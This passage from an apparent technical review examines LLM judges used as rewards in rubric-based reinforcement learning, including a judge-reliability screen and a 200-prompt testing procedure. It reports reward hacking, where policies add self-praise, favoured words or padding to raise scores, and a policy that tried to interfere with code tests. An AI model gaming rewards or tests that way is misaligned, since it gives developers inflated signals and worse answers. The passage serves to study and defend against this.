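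Criteria for what an answer should contain made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria for correctness or what to avoid made up 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. Answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The medical agent's answers had become shorter under a checker that averaged over claims, so both policies adjusted length to the scoring rule.

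These figures show that the changes occurred together, but they don't establish that the weighting caused them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights or adding criteria for what to avoid, which would test that explanation. HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to what an answer contains, so its rising scores can't show whether the medicine improved or the lists became more thorough.

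GPT-OSS-120B was mostly right about whether answers met the rubric's criteria. The reward gave almost no information about conciseness, since two answers that met the same criteria scored the same regardless of length. It favored worse answers when the policy could meet more criteria by adding material that lowered the answer's quality.

### A model of judge bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

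score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when the average bias term rises during training while true quality stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so the experiments use an ordinary language-model judge as a stand-in. A second judge adds 0.5 whenever an answer has one chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise.

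They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common among unsuccessful answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
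| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that accompanied good answers spread earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the odds ratio and the starting step, though across only six runs. This pattern is expected if the bonus adds to the reward for quality instead of replacing it. Hacking never began in the other two settings, blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced those features too rarely, which would fit the take-off threshold in the puzzle experiments.

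The size of the bonus had little effect on how fast a feature spread after that. The VerInstruct format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the format's difficulty, because the model produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. GRPO's division may partly explain why the size of the bonus mattered so little, since it cancels that size in groups whose answers otherwise earn equal rewards.

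The damage also varied with the type of bias added. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without the added bias scored 47.4. Rewarding self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, but rewarding certain words left it at 44.4, still above the untrained model. The underlying judge was informative in these runs, and the added bonus was wrong in a consistent direction. When the judge gave several answers the same quality score, the bonus alone determined which of them training reinforced.

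## Testing a judge before training

Wang and colleagues built the bias into their judge, so they knew what it was. A developer with an ordinary judge has to look for its faults, which takes the least work before training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for a family of language models meant for legal, tax and journalistic work. Thomson Reuters built the models with Imperial College London from two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B.

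About two thirds of the rewards in their reinforcement learning came from language-model judges, which graded things like legal reasoning, drafting and relevance. The training method, GSPO, normalizes rewards by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, and the team left out the KL penalty. A judge whose scores were nearly equal apart from random variation would therefore have caused full-sized policy updates in random directions.

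### The Thomson screen

Chen and colleagues distinguish two properties of a judge. Calibration is how well differences in its scores match the differences in quality that legal experts see. Reliability is how clearly score differences between answers to one prompt stand out from the variation when the judge scores the same answer repeatedly. Experts can't review the scores every time a developer edits the judge's prompt or changes its model, so the team used reliability as a first test that didn't require experts and left calibration to the experts.

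The screen uses a fixed set of prompts with several answers to each. Every answer goes to the same judge several times under identical settings. Any differences between the scores of one answer are noise, because the answer hasn't changed. During training, however, the judge scores each answer only once, and the variance of those single scores within a group has two parts:

total variance = between-answer variance + judge variance

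Between-answer variance is how much the answers' expected scores differ, where an expected score is the average over endless calls. The repeated calls provide the judge variance, and subtraction provides the rest. The screen's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then

SNR² = between-answer variance / judge variance = (total variance / judge variance) − 1

Suppose the between-answer variance is 0.004 and the judge variance is 0.012. The total is 0.016, so SNR² is 0.016/0.012 − 1 = 0.33, and the SNR is 0.58. Three quarters of the total variance is noise, though a developer who saw only the total might think the judge was separating the answers. At an SNR of 1, the between-answer variance equals the judge variance.

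The screen influenced how the team designed the final judges. They let a judge check several related claims in one call, but tested how many it could handle before its grading became ambiguous. They used larger judges only where a better prompt or rubric was not enough. They also replaced single overall grades with four to six separate criteria, because a judge that weighs several qualities at once may weigh them differently on each call.

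Chen and colleagues report that the SNR predicted whether a reward would rise during training, though they call it an imperfect measure. In describing the screen, they don't name the judges that passed or give their ratios or a pass mark, so readers can't check the claim. In the smaller model's training curves, the reward for understandable reports rose from about 0.91 to 0.95, while the reward for complete ones stayed fairly flat and noisy. Comparing the two judges' ratios with these curves would have tested the claim, but Chen and colleagues don't make that comparison. A rising reward is also weak evidence of a better policy, as the runs with RM-Gemma-2B showed.

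Zhang, Li and colleagues provide some independent evidence from rubric experiments in which each judge evaluated the same answers five times. Judging all criteria in one call lowered agreement between repeats in 7 of 8 settings and produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. But the most repeatable format, a verdict with no explanation, produced the best policy in only 3 of 16 comparisons, while a verdict followed by an explanation did so in 12. Many of the differences were small. These results support using repeatability to reject bad judges but not to rank acceptable ones. Chen and colleagues used their screen in the same way.

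### Reliability and repeated calls

The usual definition of reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers. If a developer averages k calls per answer, the noise shrinks by a factor of k:

reliability = between-answer variance / (between-answer variance + judge variance / k)

In the example, one call has a reliability of 0.004/0.016 = 0.25, and averaging four calls raises it to 0.004/0.007 = 0.57. For a single call, reliability equals SNR²/(1 + SNR²), so it carries the same information as the Thomson ratio. An SNR of 1 corresponds to a reliability of 0.5.

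*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) connects judge noise to GRPO through how often an answer's advantage has the right sign. The table applies this to the example, assuming normally distributed noise and an answer whose expected score is one standard deviation above the average of its group of eight.

| Calls averaged | Reliability | Advantage has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 73% |
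| 2 | 0.40 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 89% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 98% |

Training can still work with a reliability of 0.25, because random noise mostly slows learning, as in the experiments of Rad and colleagues. The noise also inflates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With one judge call, this halves the part of the advantage that reflects real differences.

Calling the judge twelve times per answer would take a lot of compute in training. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes dividing a limited number of calls so that the answers whose scores vary most get more of them. The largest error in any answer's average score is then smaller than if every answer got the same number of calls.

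A developer can also make a judge look reliable without improving it, by lowering its temperature. This setting controls how much randomness a language model uses in choosing its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the chosen temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. At a temperature of zero, one judge gave exactly the same scores every time. Its judge variance would be zero and its SNR infinite, even if its scores depended on the exact wording of its instructions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that repeated calls and reworded instructions test different kinds of stability, and that a judge can improve on one while getting worse on the other. A thorough test therefore includes both repeated calls and reworded instructions.

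Reliability also depends on how much the answers vary. If the same judge from the example scored a more varied set, with a between-answer variance of 0.048, its reliability would be 0.80. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes an earlier paper for overlooking this and treating low reliability as a sign that a model cannot judge.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to form one-sided attachments to them, shows the effect in practice. Two judges scored conversations with eight chatbots. They agreed more closely across all the conversations than within any one chatbot's, because much of their agreement was about which chatbots behaved worse. The judges agreed better on how to rank a chatbot's conversations when its scores varied more (the correlation between variation and agreement was 0.95). The chatbot on which their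 scores were closest on average had the second-lowest agreement in rankings. Agreement measured on a benchmark that mixes chatbots can therefore greatly overstate a judge's reliability for GRPO, which compares one policy's answers to the same prompt.

The Thomson ratio avoids this by comparing answers within prompts, but it pools the variances of all prompts. In the example, a between-answer variance of 0.004 could be the average of 0.008 on half of the prompts and zero on the rest. Single calls would then have a reliability of 0.40 on the first half and zero on the second. GRPO and GSPO would still give both halves full-sized advantages, so the ratio is worth checking for each prompt, or at least separately for easy and hard prompts.

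### A test on 200 prompts

The following procedure combines the Thomson screen with checks from other studies:

1. Take about 200 training prompts and have the starting policy write a group of answers to each, with the group size and settings of the planned run.
2. Score every answer once and record how often each verdict or score occurs.
3. Count the prompts whose answers received different rewards.
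4. Score the same answers several more times.
5. Score pairs in which one answer is known to be better.
6. Read the answers that received unusual verdicts and look for what they share.

With eight answers per prompt and four judge calls per answer, the main part of the test takes 6,400 calls, far fewer than even a small training run uses.

The count of verdicts in step 2 would have immediately shown that the medical fact checker's verdicts were lopsided. But a lopsided count doesn't prove that the judge itself is at fault, because longer evidence alone changed many of that checker's verdicts. The test should also confirm that the answers in each group differ. Chen and colleagues found two faults in their training software that removed the training signal regardless of the judge. One gave requests the same random seed, which could make the answers in a group identical. The other put each attempt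 at a multi-step task in a group of its own, where its advantage was always zero.

Failed calls should be counted too. If a judge times out and its score is omitted, that answer's total is on a different scale from the rest of the group. Chen and colleagues replaced each missing score with the group's average, but this reduces the variance, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. They then scaled down the advantages of groups with many missing scores.

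For step 3, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, define a simple measure in their work on training models to solve maths problems:

η = share of prompts whose group has a reward variance above zero

This equals one minus the uniformity rate, so it is the share of groups that can produce an update. The tie rate adds detail about those groups.

The judge that returns "neutral" 97% of the time has an η of 21.6% with eight answers per prompt. On 200 prompts, that would be about 43 mixed groups. The standard error is

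√(0.216 × 0.784 / 200) = 0.029

or about 3 percentage points, so the test would usually give a figure between 16% and 27%. That is precise enough to show that most groups will be silent, but not to choose between judges with true shares of 20% and 24%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Group size matters as well. The same judge would have an η of 11.5% with four answers per prompt and 38.6% with sixteen.

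A noisy judge that scores from 0 to 100 can have an η near 100% even if all the answers are equally good. Repeating the calls in step 4 exposes this. For a judge that accepts or rejects, repeating only the rare verdicts takes fewer calls. Of 1,600 answers, the 97% judge would reward about 48. If it rewards answers at random, judging those 48 a second time should reward only one or two of them again. If it rewards most of them again, it is responding to something in the answers, which could be quality or a quirk. A checker that always gives the same output for the same input will reward all 48 again, so only the last two steps can help.

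In step 5, the pairs show whether the judge prefers better answers. A developer can make them by damaging good answers, as Han and colleagues did to train their reward model. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test should also include pairs of the policy's own answers, ranked by an expert or an answer key. If a judge picks the better answer in 75% of 100 pairs, the standard error of that accuracy is about 4 percentage points. Pairs with the same content but a different length, format or language are also useful, because a good judge should score both answers about equally.

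Step 6 works best within groups, because GRPO compares answers within each group. Suppose 43 groups of eight answers each contain one rewarded answer, and in 30 of those groups the rewarded answer is the shortest. Chance would produce about five such cases, so the judge is probably rewarding brevity or something that goes with it. To find out which, the developer can shorten some unrewarded answers without changing their content and score them again. A developer who checks enough features will find a few that differ between rewarded and unrewarded answers by chance, so a suspicious pattern needs checking on new answers.

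### Choosing questions that the policy can learn from

The same measurements can show that the questions are at fault, not the judge. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on open-ended requests, each with its own rubric. Many requests were too vague to grade consistently, so a language model rewrote them as narrower questions.

Simple rewriting backfired when it turned a question about safe testosterone levels into one about the upper limit in a particular medical guideline. The rubric then required details of that guideline, and all four sampled answers failed all six criteria. The researchers' method instead built a scenario around points from good reference answers. It described an athlete with a high test result and asked for an assessment, and 10 of the 13 criteria separated the four answers. In the three cases they show, simple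 rewriting produced no useful criteria out of 16, while their method produced 22 out of 29.

Four answers are too few to dismiss a criterion. If the policy meets a criterion 10% of the time, all four answers will get the same verdict in about 66% of samples.

The researchers then kept only questions on which the starting policy had a pass rate between 20% and 50%. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, the model scored 71.0 before reinforcement learning and 76.5 after it. Without the filter it scored 69.7, slightly worse than before this training. They also tried other ranges:

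| Pass rates kept | Training questions | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Chinese legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

They conclude that having a filter matters much more than its exact limits. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the second set of results with a newer evaluation judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under that judge, the whole training run gained 2.6 points on hard prompts instead of 5.5, and the comparison doesn't include a run without a filter. The 10–30% range also left less than half as much training data, so its weaker results may not be due to difficulty.

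An average pass rate doesn't guarantee a training signal either. If every answer meets the same two of five equally weighted criteria, the pass rate is 40% but all the rewards are equal. Filtering by η as well would remove such questions.

### Lenient and strict judges

Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared five judges with human annotators on 100 verdicts. The reported error counts and agreement statistics imply that the annotators accepted about 42 of the 100, which makes it possible to estimate Youden's J.

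| Judge | Agreement | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 15 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 | 0.57 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B are about equally accurate, but one tends to pass criteria it should fail and the other tends to fail criteria it should pass. As a policy improves, a lenient judge will reach the point of passing every criterion sooner than a strict one. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts and reasoning, which may have influenced them. Also, 100 verdicts are too few to distinguish judges whose accuracy differs by only a few points.

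The choice of judge made little difference to training. Policies trained with Qwen3-235B, the much smaller Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2, 71.9 and 70.4 on hard prompts. Qwen3-235B produced slightly fewer groups with only passes or only failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer answers, so the policy trained with it hit the length limit more often. The researchers conclude that applying a rubric consistently matters more than a judge's general ability. However, all three judges used the same carefully filtered questions, and they might differ more on vague ones.

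*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that a bigger judge isn't necessarily better. It compared two judges, an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, in this case one with 1.7 billion parameters. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 on science questions, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the larger judge, and the probe needed about a tenth of the judging time. But GPT-4o had labelled the probe's training data and also graded the final policies, so training with the probe may have fitted the policy to that grader.

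### What the tests miss

A judge with a stable bias passes a reliability test easily. If it always adds 0.1 to answers in a confident tone, the bonus counts as a real difference between answers and raises the SNR. Averaging more calls makes the score more precise but does not remove the bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, yet their scores were biased in different directions.

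Such a bias can look convincing. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compared two modes of running seven models, and a language-model judge gave all seven higher scores in the continuous mode, by up to 8.4%. A judge from another model family gave all seven lower scores in that mode, and the two judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of only 0.07. When the original judge saw only what a user would hear, without the models' written reasoning, most of the continuous mode's advantage disappeared for six of the seven models. It is therefore useful to test with a second judge, though two judges can share a bias.

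The sample may also contain no example of the flaw that later determines the outcome of training. In the LeetCode experiments, the untrained policy tried to interfere with the tests in 0.09% of its answers. A sample of 1,600 answers would contain one or two such attempts on average, with a 24% chance of containing none. A developer can look for rare flaws by writing answers that try to cheat and checking whether the judge accepts them, but this finds only the tricks that someone thinks of.

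A judge that passes every test may still become uninformative during training, because the policy changes. As the policy's answers become more alike, the between-answer variance shrinks while the judge's noise stays about the same. If the between-answer variance in the example fell from 0.004 to 0.001, the reliability of one call would fall from 0.25 to 0.08. The policy may also start to produce answers that the judge scores incorrectly. In QUBRIC's comparison run on the original, vague requests, the gap between the training reward and the reward on held-out questions widened, and the answers grew 56% longer.

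The tests need repeating during training, with new answers from the current policy. The results may change because the policy has changed or because the judge has, for example when a company updates a model that the developer accesses through an API. Rescoring some of the original answers at each check separates the two causes, since any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.
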